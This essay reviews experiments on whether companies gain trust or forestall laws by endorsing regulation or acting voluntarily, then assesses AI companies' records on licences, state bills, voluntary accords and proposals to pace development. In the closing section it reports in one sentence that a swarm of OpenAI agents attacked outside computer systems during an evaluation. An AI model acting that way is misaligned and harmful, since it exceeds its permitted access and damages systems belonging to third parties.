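Audiences can more easily tell whether a politician is arguing against their own interest than whether a company is. Most Americans know that a Republican gains when a Democratic reform looks bad, but far fewer could say whether a product standard would cost the market leader more than its competitors.

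### When a good deed makes things worse

In three experiments published in 2006, Yeosun Yoon, Zeynep Gürhan-Canli and Norbert Schwarz studied how good works, such as donations to a cause, affect the image of companies with bad reputations. They did not test calls for regulation. Good works improved a company's image when people thought its motives were sincere, had no effect when the motives were unclear, and damaged the image when people thought the motives were insincere.

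People were most suspicious when a company supported a cause closely connected with the harm it did, as when a cigarette maker supports cancer research. The damage was worse if they learned about the support from the company itself. A company could keep its support from backfiring by spending more on the cause than on publicity. In 2000, Philip Morris spent more on publicising its charity than on the charity itself.

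A call for regulation has most of the features that caused trouble in these experiments. It always concerns harm the company itself causes, and the public usually hears about it from the company. It also costs almost nothing, so nearly all the money a company like Facebook spends on one goes to publicity. If the results carry over, a disliked company would do better to meet the proposed standard first and let someone else report it. They may not carry over completely, because a law, unlike a donation, binds the company.

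Suspicion can also lead audiences to withhold judgment rather than turn against a speaker. In 1990 Steven Fein, James Hilton and Dale Miller published experiments in which participants judged a writer's real opinion from an essay. People usually assume that writers mean what they say, even when somebody has told them what to write. But readers who had reason to suspect that the writer was trying to please someone with power over him placed his real opinion near the middle of the scale. Withholding judgment is also reasonable when either good or bad motives could explain a company's call for regulation, and it matches Yoon and colleagues' finding that good works have no effect when motives are unclear.

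Audiences can distrust even speakers who have nothing to sell. *Perceived Motives of Scientists Affect Believability of Climate Science*, a summary by the environmental education association NAAEE, describes a study in which trust in climate scientists fell when people thought the scientists intended to persuade them. Participants had seen none of the scientists' data, but the change in trust also affected whether they meant to act on climate change. Advertising a call for regulation, as AT&T and Facebook did, has the disadvantage that an advertisement can hardly hide the intention to persuade.

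### Hiding who is speaking

If an obvious interest makes a company less persuasive, the company can speak through someone who seems to have no stake. A social psychology textbook from Macmillan describes agencies that pay writers to pose online as delighted customers and add typing errors to seem like ordinary people. Facebook used a more respectable version of this tactic when it funded American Edge.

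*The UK public's trust in tobacco industry involvement in science* (2024) tested this with a real example. In 2017 Philip Morris International, which sells Marlboro outside the United States, launched the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World and originally pledged it $1 billion over 12 years. In October 2020 the researchers, who included tobacco-control specialists at the University of Bath, recruited 1,580 British adults. Each read a description of the company, the foundation or Cancer Research UK, a charity with no tobacco funding. The descriptions came from the organisations' own websites, and the foundation's did not mention its funding. Participants rated how far they trusted the organisation's scientists, its findings and its use of those findings.

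The company was trusted least, scoring 4.66 against 5.04 for the foundation and 5.79 for Cancer Research UK, but the gap was smaller than the company's history might suggest. The researchers dropped 243 people who had no opinion on at least one question, so the scores describe the more opinionated part of the public.

They then told the foundation's group who had paid for it and repeated the questions. Trust in the scientists' honesty and good intentions fell, as did trust in their findings and in how the foundation would use them. Trust in their competence did not change. This matches the distinction from 1978, because participants still thought the scientists knew the facts but became less confident that they would report them fairly. The falls were modest, about a quarter of the standard deviation of the changes in people's answers. No group answered twice without learning about the funding,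 so some of the fall may come from being asked again.

People with more conservative views trusted Philip Morris International more, and their trust in the foundation fell less when they learned who funded it. Knowing a speaker's interest therefore doesn't affect everyone equally, since people who think well of business in general have less reason to suspect a particular company.

The British study measured trust in a speaker with an interest in the outcome, but not in one arguing against that interest. It also noted that few experiments have tested the effects of what corporations do, so much of the evidence here comes from studies involving lawyers, judges and students applying for scholarships.

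### The audience must believe that the position hurts

According to Petty and colleagues, the effect occurs only if the audience thinks the speaker has an interest in the matter and expects the speaker to follow it. Real audiences often do not recognize the speaker's interest. Many of the young Californians in the advertising experiment did not know that Philip Morris sold tobacco, so they had little reason to be impressed that it wanted tobacco regulated.

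The second condition, surprise, becomes harder to meet with repetition. Napolitano was surprising because criminals do not usually campaign for prosecutors. If companies in an industry routinely ask for regulation, the audience learns to expect it, and the next company to ask gets less credit even if it is sincere.

Listeners who understand business may think a company would benefit from the regulation it requests. A small retailer who hears Facebook ask for stricter content rules might assume they would cost Facebook money, while a rival who knows the size of Facebook's safety staff would see the request as self-serving. Audiences can also change their minds later, when somebody publishes the company's internal papers or works out what the rule would cost its competitors.

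None of the experiments described here varied the stated cost of a proposed rule to a company and to its rivals. In a simple test, one group could read that a safety law would cost the company $100 million a year and its competitors nothing, another that it would cost the competitors more, and a third could read nothing about costs. If arguing against interest works for companies as it did for Napolitano, trust should be highest in the first group. The third group would show what people assume when they aren't told the costs, as most aren't when they hear a real call for regulation.

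## Experiments on how companies' positions affect support for regulation

The experiments with lawyers, judges and scholarship students mostly measured whether an audience trusted a speaker and found the argument persuasive. Political scientists and legal scholars have also run experiments in which people read about companies and a proposed rule, then say how much they support the rule. Almost all of these concern the environment. They are better evidence about raising rivals' costs and forestalling regulation than about whether calling for regulation makes a company more trusted.

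### When people learn whom a rule would hurt

People who hear a large company ask for a rule may suspect that the rule would hurt smaller companies more. Menon, Nissen and Osgood (2025), in *Climate regulation's effects on businesses and public support for climate action*, tested how this belief affects support for the rule, though no company in their experiment asked for anything.

In February 2023, Menon and colleagues asked 2,000 American adults which companies would find it easiest to comply with limits on greenhouse gases. The most common answer, at 29%, was companies that emit little, but 21% chose large companies. Another 21% thought small and medium-sized companies would find compliance hardest. People who gave these answers about company size supported climate rules less than those who answered in terms of emissions. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for income,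 party and ideology. The survey can't show whether these beliefs reduced support, since people who already dislike climate rules may adopt the argument about small businesses because it sounds respectable.

The experiment involved another 2,000 Americans, of whom 800 read one text, 800 read another and 400 read none. Both texts began by saying that the United States was working on rules that might slow climate change but would cost companies money. One then said that the rules would be especially costly for small and medium-sized companies, some of which "may even shut down", and would do less harm to large ones. The other made the same claims, but with heavy emitters in place of the smaller companies and low emitters in place of the large ones. Everyone then rated their support for new rules on a seven-point scale.

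The text about small companies lowered support, compared with both the other text and no text. The text about heavy emitters made almost no difference, perhaps because the argument was already familiar. In Menon and colleagues' first survey, 35% of respondents said heavy emitters would find compliance hardest, which was the most common answer.

Before the experiment, participants rated their feelings towards "Corporate America" from 0 to 100. Among the half with colder feelings, support was 0.57 points lower after the text about small companies than after the text about emitters. Among the warmer half, it was 0.31 points lower. The difference between the halves was not statistically significant in the simplest analysis, but it was larger and significant once Menon and colleagues controlled for personal characteristics. They argue that people judge a rule partly by whether it burdens those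 who deserve it. In a 2022 Gallup poll they cite, 97% of Americans had a positive view of small businesses and 46% of large ones.

Other answers partly support this explanation. People who read about small companies agreed more that the rules might harm businesses that "haven't done anything wrong" and worried more about their own jobs, both by 0.16 points on a five-point scale. But the text did not affect employees of small companies noticeably more than employees of large ones, which would be odd if people were mainly protecting their own livelihoods.

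The text combined two claims, that large companies would cope and that small ones might close. Sympathy for family businesses that might close could explain much of the fall in support, although the ratings of Corporate America suggest that dislike of large companies also contributed.

The experiment measures support for the rule, not trust. Its result is a problem for campaigners who want a rule that a large company also wants. R.J. Reynolds called the tobacco bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", and Senator Wyden warned that Facebook's proposal would hurt start-ups. If the result holds in cases like these, the charges reduce support for the rule as well as damaging the company, even when the rule would protect the public. Menon and colleagues see the same danger for the American left, which tends to condemn big business while wanting climate rules that some big businesses support.

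### A voluntary step by the whole industry

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested directly whether companies can forestall laws by regulating themselves. They surveyed people who might press for a law or write one. The first online questionnaire, in late 2013, went to members, donors and email subscribers of the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, and 2,374 of them completed it. In 2014, 1,722 people who had signed a petition on climate change and 1,708 American adults chosen to resemble the population also completed online questionnaires. The researchers then surveyed 923 government officials in 2015 and another group of 608 in 2016. Fewer than one in ten of the officials invited took part, and at least three-quarters of those who did worked in local government, so the results for officials are weak evidence about Congress.

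Each member of the public considered two of six environmental issues, and each activist considered three. For cars, the question was whether the government should require every new car to get at least 60 miles per gallon by 2020, with one argument for the rule and one against. Participants were then asked to suppose that all car companies voluntarily agreed to reach 50 miles per gallon, or 40 in another version, and also to suppose that only half the companies agreed. Federal rules already required an average of 38 to 39 miles per gallon by 2020, so the promise of 40 was small, although it applied to every car and not just the average.

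Malhotra and colleagues converted support for the strict rule to a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows how much each voluntary step changed support among the two groups of activists, on the first issue they considered. The figures come from the article's supporting information.

| Voluntary step | Audubon affiliates | Petition signers |
|---|---|---|
| All companies, larger step | −20 | −19 |
| All companies, smaller step | −16 | −13 |
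| Half the companies, larger step | −3 | −1 |
| Half the companies, smaller step | −3 | 0 |

Support for the law fell far more when every company took a small step than when half of them took a larger one. A trade association that can sign up all its members, as the chemical makers' association did with Responsible Care, is therefore better placed to prevent a law than a single conscientious company.

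The order of the scenarios made some difference. Audubon affiliates who first considered a step by half the industry lowered their support by 3 to 6 points. Those who had just considered a step by the whole industry did not lower their support when asked about half, perhaps because half now seemed inadequate by comparison. In a 2017 working paper, Malhotra and colleagues wrote that the effect appeared only when nearly all companies joined, but in the published article they wrote that it was strongest when all companies did.

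The article reports that voters and officials also became less supportive of strict rules. None of these people was necessarily misled. One of the six issues was a ban on neonicotinoids, insecticides that may kill bees. If every manufacturer stopped selling them to farmers whose crops attract bees, a ban would do less good, so a sensible person might want it less. Whether the public loses depends on how much the voluntary step achieves. Participants were asked to assume that the companies had taken that step, but real audiences have only the companies' promise and may doubt it.

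### Experiments that found little, or the opposite

In *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (2019), Dana and Nadler found in two studies that announcing companies' voluntary adoption of a contested practice, such as selling cage-free eggs, could raise public support for a law requiring it, though the effect depended on people's politics. They suggest that legislators could use companies' endorsements when explaining a law to the public. Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), apparently describing the same work in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, call the increase moderate and say it appeared mainly among conservatives.

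The two sets of results may both be right, because the laws were different. In Dana and Nadler's studies, the law required what companies had already begun to do, which showed that it was practical. In Malhotra and colleagues' experiments, the law was much stricter than the voluntary step, so people could see the step as a substitute for the law. If so, a company that wants to forestall a law would do better to take a step that is weaker than the law's requirements or different from them.

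Regulators may react to voluntary steps differently from the public. Dana and Nadler cite research suggesting that regulators sometimes demand more from firms that have shown they can do more, and that a firm might adopt costly measures to trigger tougher rules that raise its rivals' costs.

Kim and colleagues suspected that companies' voluntary steps affect support for regulation in two ways that largely cancel out. Learning that a company is acting may make a law seem less necessary, because the problem appears to be getting solved already, but it may also make a law seem feasible. They ran two experiments with more than 2,800 Americans in total, using real companies' publicity instead of imaginary pledges.

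In one experiment, people read about Walmart's efforts, supported by the environmental group Friends of the Earth, to reduce neonicotinoids. Kim and colleagues picked this topic because it had produced Malhotra and colleagues' largest effect and because few people have firm opinions about insecticides. They measured support for three rules: a ban on lawn and garden use, a full ban, and a labelling requirement.

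Support for the rules was about 3 points out of 100 higher among people who read about Walmart than among people who did not. When the same people answered before and after reading, their support rose by about 5 points. Readers thought Walmart was less likely to oppose the rules, which was associated with more support. They also thought someone was already fixing the problem, which was associated with less support. This fits with reading having opposing effects on support, but people who differ in one belief usually differ in others too, so the evidence for how the effect works is weaker than the evidence for its size.

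Kim and colleagues also repeated Malhotra and colleagues' test of how a step by the whole industry affects support for regulation. They found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check on whether they had absorbed the information, support fell by less than 2 points, a marginally significant drop.

For the general public, I trust the smaller estimates more. Kim and colleagues registered their plans in advance and chose conditions that would make people's opinions easy to change, yet found little effect. But the figures in the table above came from activists, who probably wanted strict rules to begin with and so had more support to lose. Kim and colleagues did not survey activists or officials, and they acknowledge that their studies provide little evidence on whether voluntary steps help a company with regulators or campaigners.

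*Is sustainable finance a dangerous placebo?* (2023) also found no drop in support for regulation when researchers offered some of 2,051 Swiss residents a chance to invest in a climate-conscious fund shortly before a real referendum on a climate law. Participants seemed to overestimate how much good the fund would do, however. This is only indirect evidence, because the experiment tested an investment offer and not a company's promise to change its own conduct.

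### Accusing companies of greenwashing

Campaigners often call a company's voluntary programme greenwashing, meaning that the company is exaggerating how much it does for the environment. Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, tested whether this accusation makes people want a law. In late 2019, a sample of 2,112 Swiss adults of voting age read about either plastic packaging in shops or emissions from imported cars. Placebo texts described how a member of parliament can propose a law.

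Some participants read only the companies' side. The packaging version described how retailers such as Migros and Coop were voluntarily replacing disposable plastic and had promised to save at least 12,000 tonnes of packaging by the end of 2020, almost 5% of Swiss households' plastic waste. Others read the same text followed by what looked like a magazine article headed "Paper is not better". It reported that paper packaging takes more water, energy and chemicals to make, and said companies' environmental claims were "frequently" a "bold lie".

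The accusation damaged the companies' credibility. People who read it rated voluntary measures 0.68 points less effective on a seven-point scale than people who read the placebo did, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. They also agreed more strongly, by 0.48 points, that protecting the environment was against the companies' economic interest. Kolcava treats this belief as a shortcut people use to judge whether a company means what it promises, so his study comes closer than most to measuring trust.

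Participants who read the accusation did not differ significantly from the placebo group in their support for a law requiring companies to report their progress or for a law sharply reducing disposable products or fossil-fuel cars. For cars alone, support for mandatory reporting rose by 0.24 points, but this was only marginally significant.

Support for limits on disposable products was already high, so it had little room to rise. The accusation also made readers of the packaging text feel that consumers had more responsibility, which may have weakened their demand for a law. In the car version, the accusation made people expect regulation to cost consumers less, perhaps because companies that had done little could still make cheap improvements.

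Political differences also help explain the small average change. On the left, the companies' own text reduced support for government action, as voluntary steps did among the activists in Malhotra and colleagues' study. The accusation offset this reduction but didn't raise support above the placebo group's level. On the right, support rose slightly but not significantly after the companies' text, and rose significantly after the accusation in some comparisons. The direction matches the finding that a company's actions persuade conservatives in particular to support a law. Kolcava did not assign people their politics, so the subgroup results are suggestive at best.

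A campaign against greenwashing may therefore convince people that a company is insincere without winning their support for a law. The campaigners who opposed Philip Morris's FDA bill were trying to change people's opinions of both the company's sincerity and the bill.

### Does it matter who endorses a rule?

A call for regulation is also an endorsement, and several experiments have varied who endorses a climate policy. The largest, *Can interest groups shape public opinion?* (Hartmann, Stuckatz and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 9,000 people in May and June 2022, half in Germany and half in Britain. It tested two policies, a subsidy for buying electric cars and a carbon tax.

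Participants saw a text, a flyer or a video. Depending on their group, it mentioned no supporter, the environmental group Greenpeace, or Greenpeace along with a broad coalition, a protest or both. The coalition included the main business federations, trade unions and charities, so businesses never appeared as the only supporters. Participants then stated how they would vote in a referendum on the policy. They could also sign a letter for or against the policy, which the researchers forwarded to the relevant minister.

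An unsigned flyer raised support for the car subsidy about as much as any message from Greenpeace or the coalition. The number of people willing to send a supportive letter followed the same pattern. Only the video raised support for the carbon tax. A message from Greenpeace alone made people more likely to send a letter supporting the tax, but not to vote for it. Adding business groups and unions to Greenpeace did not increase support further for either policy.

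Hartmann and colleagues also examined why messages about the car subsidy worked. Seeing one raised people's estimates of public support for the policy by roughly 7 to 12 percentage points, but did not make them think the issue was more important. This result does not suggest that hearing organisations ask for a climate policy makes people more worried about the climate.

The study mainly measured support for a policy, and Greenpeace's support for climate policy is unsurprising. Hartmann and colleagues could not rule out that the endorsement added nothing because participants already expected it, so they suggested testing a less predictable supporter, such as a motorists' association in favour of a carbon tax. An earlier study by Andreas Dür had found that the source of a message matters most when a group takes an unexpected position.

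*What Shapes Public Support for Climate Change Mitigation Policies?* (Rinscheid, Pianta and Weber, 2020) reports an October 2018 experiment in which 1,520 Americans saw eight pairs of imaginary proposals for phasing out fossil-fuel cars in their state. Each proposal listed its timing, cost, effect on pollution, type of policy and a supporter: the Democratic Party, the Republican Party, Greenpeace or the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers. The researchers varied these details at random to estimate the effect of each one separately. Participants chose between the proposals in each pair and rated how likely they were to vote for each.

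A carmakers' association that backs a ban on most of what its members sell appears to argue against its own interest much more clearly than Facebook did. Yet its endorsement had little effect, whether or not people trusted it, except that people who strongly mistrusted it preferred proposals backed by Greenpeace. Endorsements by political parties had a much larger effect. Among people who trusted the Democrats but not the Republicans, predicted support for a phase-out was 63% when the Democrats endorsed it and 53% when the Republicans did. Among people who trusted only the Republicans, it was 37% when the Democrats endorsed it and 48% when the Republicans did.

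The carmakers' endorsement was one line in a list, with no explanation of why they wanted the ban. Because the endorser changed from one proposal to the next, participants may have stopped finding the endorsements informative. Every proposal had one of the four supporters, so the experiment can compare them with one another but can't show whether support was higher with the carmakers' endorsement than with none.

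Rinscheid and colleagues measured trust in each organisation before the experiment, to see whether it changed the effect of an endorsement. They did not measure it afterwards, so their results don't show whether people would have trusted the carmakers more for supporting the ban.

### Coca-Cola and the bottle bill

The experiment closest to a real call for regulation is the other one by Kim and colleagues. It concerned laws under which customers pay a small deposit on a plastic bottle and get it back when they return the bottle. Coca-Cola has supported such laws in some places and opposed them in others, so the researchers could truthfully tell some participants that the company supported a proposed bill and others that the company opposed it. They told a third group nothing about the company's position.

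Half of each group also read about Coca-Cola's voluntary pledges to reduce plastic waste, making six groups in all. This let the researchers test whether good works give a company credibility that it can use when it takes a position on a law. They chose plastic waste because both parties broadly agree that it should be addressed, and they thought this agreement might make opinions easier to change.

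The pledges led people to see Coca-Cola as more moral and credible. But they had no significant effect on support for a bottle bill and did not make Coca-Cola noticeably better at persuading people to support or oppose one. A company's voluntary efforts can therefore earn it some trust without giving it more influence over which laws the public supports.

The Coca-Cola study's test of persuasion was probably too small to detect a modest effect. Kim and colleagues used a much larger sample in their Walmart study, so the Coca-Cola study had at most about 240 people in each of its six groups. Testing whether the pledges made the company more persuasive meant comparing the effect of its position on people who had read about them with the effect on people who had not. By a rough calculation, a study with groups of that size could reliably detect only a difference larger than about a third of a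 standard deviation. The effect of Walmart's efforts was about a seventh of a standard deviation.

People may also not have known whether a bottle bill would hurt Coca-Cola. A deposit makes drinks cost more at the till, but it also brings back plastic that a company can use to meet its recycling pledges. If people could not tell which position went against the company's interest, neither would have looked like a concession.

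The experiment randomly assigned Coca-Cola's position on a bill and measured the company's credibility. In their summary, Kim and colleagues attribute the gain in credibility to the pledges and do not report whether supporting the bill also raised it. Their six groups would allow that comparison, since some people heard that Coca-Cola supported the bill, some heard that it opposed it, and some heard nothing.

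## What AI companies have asked for and what it cost them

Since 2023, executives at the large AI companies have asked governments for licences, audits, transparency laws and limits on the speed of development. Several of these companies have also opposed bills that contained part of what they asked for. OpenAI has both supported and opposed rules, as Coca-Cola has with bottle bills.

An audience can sort the ways AI companies have supported regulation into four groups: those that required no sacrifice, those that used up money or time, those that limited what the company could do later, and requests for a rule that would bind rivals equally.

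### Signals that are hard to fake

In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), Rosenstock argues that AI developers can't show that their work benefits society just by publishing ethical principles, because a developer can publish them whether or not it intends to follow them. Audiences can't observe intentions, so they should look for acts that are hard to perform unless the claim is true. For example, a gazelle that leaps high in front of a predator shows that it would be hard to catch, and a slow gazelle can't copy it. The bright colours of poisonous frogs are easier to fake, and some harmless frogs have them.

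Costly signals work only if honest senders are able to send them, and Rosenstock warns that the costlier ones may keep a company from competing successfully. Signals also lose their meaning once people are rewarded for sending them. For example, British colonial officials once paid a bounty for dead cobras to reduce their numbers, and people bred cobras to collect it.

An October 2023 report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied to AI the four kinds of costly signal that Quek tested. A public promise to test models ties a company's hands, while spending on testing facilities is a sunk cost. A company pays for continuing verification in instalments, and it may recover what it spends on making models easier to interpret. The report also counts licensing requirements as a sunk cost, which makes sense for a government because it has to set up the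 system. But a company that only asks for licences pays nothing until a legislature agrees, and then its rivals pay too.

### OpenAI

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license AI systems above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke the licences. He also proposed safety standards and audits by independent experts. He asked senators not to hold back small companies and open-source developers, which counts somewhat against the idea that he wanted to raise rivals' costs. Congress was not close to creating such an agency, so OpenAI gave up nothing by proposing one.

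OpenAI had been more guarded about the EU's AI Act, which was already being drafted. In September 2022 it sent EU officials a paper arguing that GPT-3, then its best-known language model, was not a "high-risk" system in itself, although customers could use it for risky purposes. High-risk status would have brought strict legal duties. Time magazine obtained the paper and reported on it in June 2023. The paper and the licence proposal are compatible if Altman wanted licences only for much more powerful models. But a week after the Senate hearing, he said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the act. He withdrew the remark two days later.

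California's Senate Bill 1047 was a better test, because it had a real chance of becoming law in 2024. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. OpenAI opposed the bill, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that the federal government should handle such risks and that the bill could drive engineers out of the state. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise a single provision of the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

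A company can want a national law and oppose a state one without contradicting itself, as the Seattle toy maker Amy Tucker came close to doing. But Congress had no comparable bill near passage, so OpenAI was opposing the only rule available. In August 2024, the month of Kwon's letter, OpenAI supported another California bill, which would have required labels on AI-generated content. It was already attaching such labels to its images.

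In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to relieve AI companies of the hundreds of AI bills before state legislatures, in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. That May, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before the release of powerful models would be "disastrous" for American leadership. Two years earlier he had asked for an agency that could grant and withdraw licences. He may have changed his mind for good reasons, since Chinese developers had become much stronger competitors. OpenAI faced no visible consequences for the reversal, which suggests that the original request committed it to very little. In 2026 Altman published a new, detailed framework for regulation, according to Puresource News.

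### Google, Microsoft and Meta

Nine days after Altman endorsed licences, Microsoft endorsed them for the most capable models and the data centres that run them. Microsoft owned many large data centres, so it could have met such a rule more easily than a small cloud company. Google, by contrast, told the Commerce Department in June 2023 that it preferred existing regulators, advised by a central agency, to a new "Department of AI". Google had therefore asked for less regulation than OpenAI, and its later opposition to SB 1047 was less of a reversal than OpenAI's.

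Meta had a clear business reason to oppose licences and SB 1047, because it let outsiders download and modify its models and could not control what they did with them. It told Wiener that the bill would discourage such releases. In July 2025 it also refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed. Signing added little burden, since the AI Act already bound these companies and the code gave them an easier way to show compliance.

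These companies had also made promises at the White House in July 2023, including one to publish reports on the abilities and limits of any new model more powerful than those then available. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the usual report on a model's tests and risks, because it did not consider the model "frontier". Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model, and an expert on AI governance called the report "meager", according to Fortune (2025). Companies risk little by breaking such promises when the only penalty is bad press, and OpenAI could argue that it had not broken one.

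### Anthropic on actual bills

Anthropic, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees including its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in July 2024 that it would support SB 1047 only with amendments. It wanted California to hold developers responsible after a catastrophe instead of enforcing detailed rules beforehand, and to drop a planned state agency. Wiener accepted some of these changes. In August, Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic was not certain of this.

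Anthropic's support was lukewarm, and it had helped to weaken the bill, but its position still set it apart from OpenAI, Meta and one of its main investors, Google. The letters also addressed the text of a bill that might pass, so legislators could see exactly which parts the company disliked.

In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed a milder successor, Senate Bill 53, which Newsom signed three weeks later. The law requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents. Anthropic acknowledged that it and other developers already did much of this, so the law added little to Anthropic's costs while barring competitors from abandoning the same practices. The penalties are also small, at most $1 million per violation. The main duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so one violation costs at most 0.2% of a year's revenue.

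Anthropic has since asked for more than the laws of California and New York require. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that developers publish regular risk reports and engage an independent evaluator.

Companies' positions on federal preemption show more clearly what each one wants. In 2025 Congress considered banning state regulation of AI for ten years without adding federal rules in its place. Amodei argued against the ban in the New York Times, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The White House's 2026 proposal, summarised in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), would also override state AI laws and create no new regulator. Anthropic's framework calls for "surgical" preemption, in which a federal law could override state laws on the safety functions it covered, but states could regulate subjects such as child safety.

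In November 2026 Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the federal law should not protect companies from lawsuits (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A company seeking preemption for its own protection would be reluctant to accept both stricter state laws and lawsuits. Philip Morris threatened to kill any bill that touched its preemption clause, and the antifreeze makers asked for liability protection along with their standard. Amodei's position is still only a statement, and Anthropic could bargain it away when Congress writes a bill.

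### Promises and delayed releases

Anthropic had an early version of Claude in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but held it back. Amodei later said the company feared starting an arms race, according to NDTV. He also said the decision lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. CSET's report treated the delay as a costly signal of the instalment kind. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the report, was then on OpenAI's board, and Altman reportedly objected to the comparison with his own company. Nobody can know how an earlier Claude would have sold. ChatGPT's success surprised even OpenAI, so Anthropic may not have realised in 2022 how much it was giving up.

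In September 2023 Anthropic adopted a policy meant to force it to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 the company removed the unilateral commitment. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, explained that pausing alone would not help anyone if competitors carried on. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post, describes the replacement as a set of roadmaps on which the company grades itself.

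Kaplan's reason is an example of the problem Rosenstock describes, that honest companies may not be able to afford a signal costly enough to be believed. But Anthropic knew about its competitors when it made the promise. Breaking it doesn't seem to have hurt the company with investors. Anthropic was valued at $380 billion in February, and by September a leaked prospectus for its stock market listing set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. California's new law also allowed the change, since it lets a developer rewrite its safety framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons.

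The same month, Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and hours later OpenAI announced its own deal for classified networks, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*. The refusal is evidence about Anthropic's willingness to lose business over a principle, though it was not a call for regulation. The net cost is again uncertain, because the publicity helped make Claude the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store.

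In April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, and withheld the model from general release. According to *The Deferral Trap*, selected technology partners got access first so they could strengthen their defences. OpenAI had done something similar with GPT-2 in 2019, when Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, was its policy director.

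Anthropic later added safeguards and put Mythos on sale. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry, complained that the company had "played the media like a fiddle". If the safeguards work, the delay served its stated purpose. Either way, Anthropic gave up only several months of general sales and got a great deal of attention in return.

### Money for elections

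In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation. The gift is a sunk cost, but a small one for Anthropic. Its revenue was then running at $14 billion a year, so the gift equalled about half a day's worth.

Opponents of strict AI laws spent more. Leading the Future, a super PAC, raised over $100 million from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's, but a legislator who heard Altman ask for regulation could reasonably wonder which executive spoke for the company. The PAC's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state AI safety law. Meta set up its own committees for state elections.

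These contributions are evidence of which rules a donor wants or fears, but the campaigning may not have achieved much. The AI policy newsletter Transformer concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that the industry's groups did poorly in the November midterms and pro-safety groups did well, but that AI decided few races.

### The White House accord and the Paris Call

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. "Super Intelligence" is his administration's term for AI. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*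 that some companies were already taking these steps or had promised to.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, drafted the accord, which was a form of self-regulation. He discussed the idea with the Speaker of the House at a state dinner, then circulated a text before the signing. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) describes the final version as one page long, with no penalties or dates. The signatories left open turning the steps into law later, and both Zuckerberg and Amodei called the accord a start. But the accord could also prevent such a law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as making self-regulation Washington's response to a run of safety failures. On the day he signed it, Trump promised that the government would not limit AI's development.

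In early December the six companies each agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a meeting of its board committee. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, pointed out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The dates make the accord slightly harder to break, since reporters can ask each company on 1 January who its auditor is, though they would learn less about whether the auditor can see anything important.

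Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, though they attended the lunch where the others agreed to it. On 9 November Microsoft did sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, seven other companies and six countries. Google and Meta did not sign it. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the signatories promised to share warnings about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate", with no deadlines or common limits on risk. A company could sign this without changing anything it did, because it could decide that testing wasn't appropriate.

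The companies may have accepted more demanding terms in private. After an executive order of 2 June 2026, the government drew up a voluntary framework for reviewing the most advanced AI models but did not publish it. In *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), AI policy advocates asked Trump to release it. Until he does, outsiders can't tell what, if anything, a company gives up by cooperating.

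### Pacing the frontier

In September 2026, Amodei proposed slowing the rate at which companies improve their models. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026): AI was now speeding up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems during an evaluation. He wanted every leading company to first give outside evaluators access like an employee's. Companies in democracies would then agree on joint limits on progress, and finally there would be an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step alone and asked governments to make its competitors follow.

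Of everything in this record, admitting evaluators comes closest to what Rosenstock calls an unfakeable signal, because evaluators could see if a company ignored its own safety rules. Anthropic has since begun working with evaluators, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). But no law requires it to continue, and the public depends on what the evaluators are able to report.

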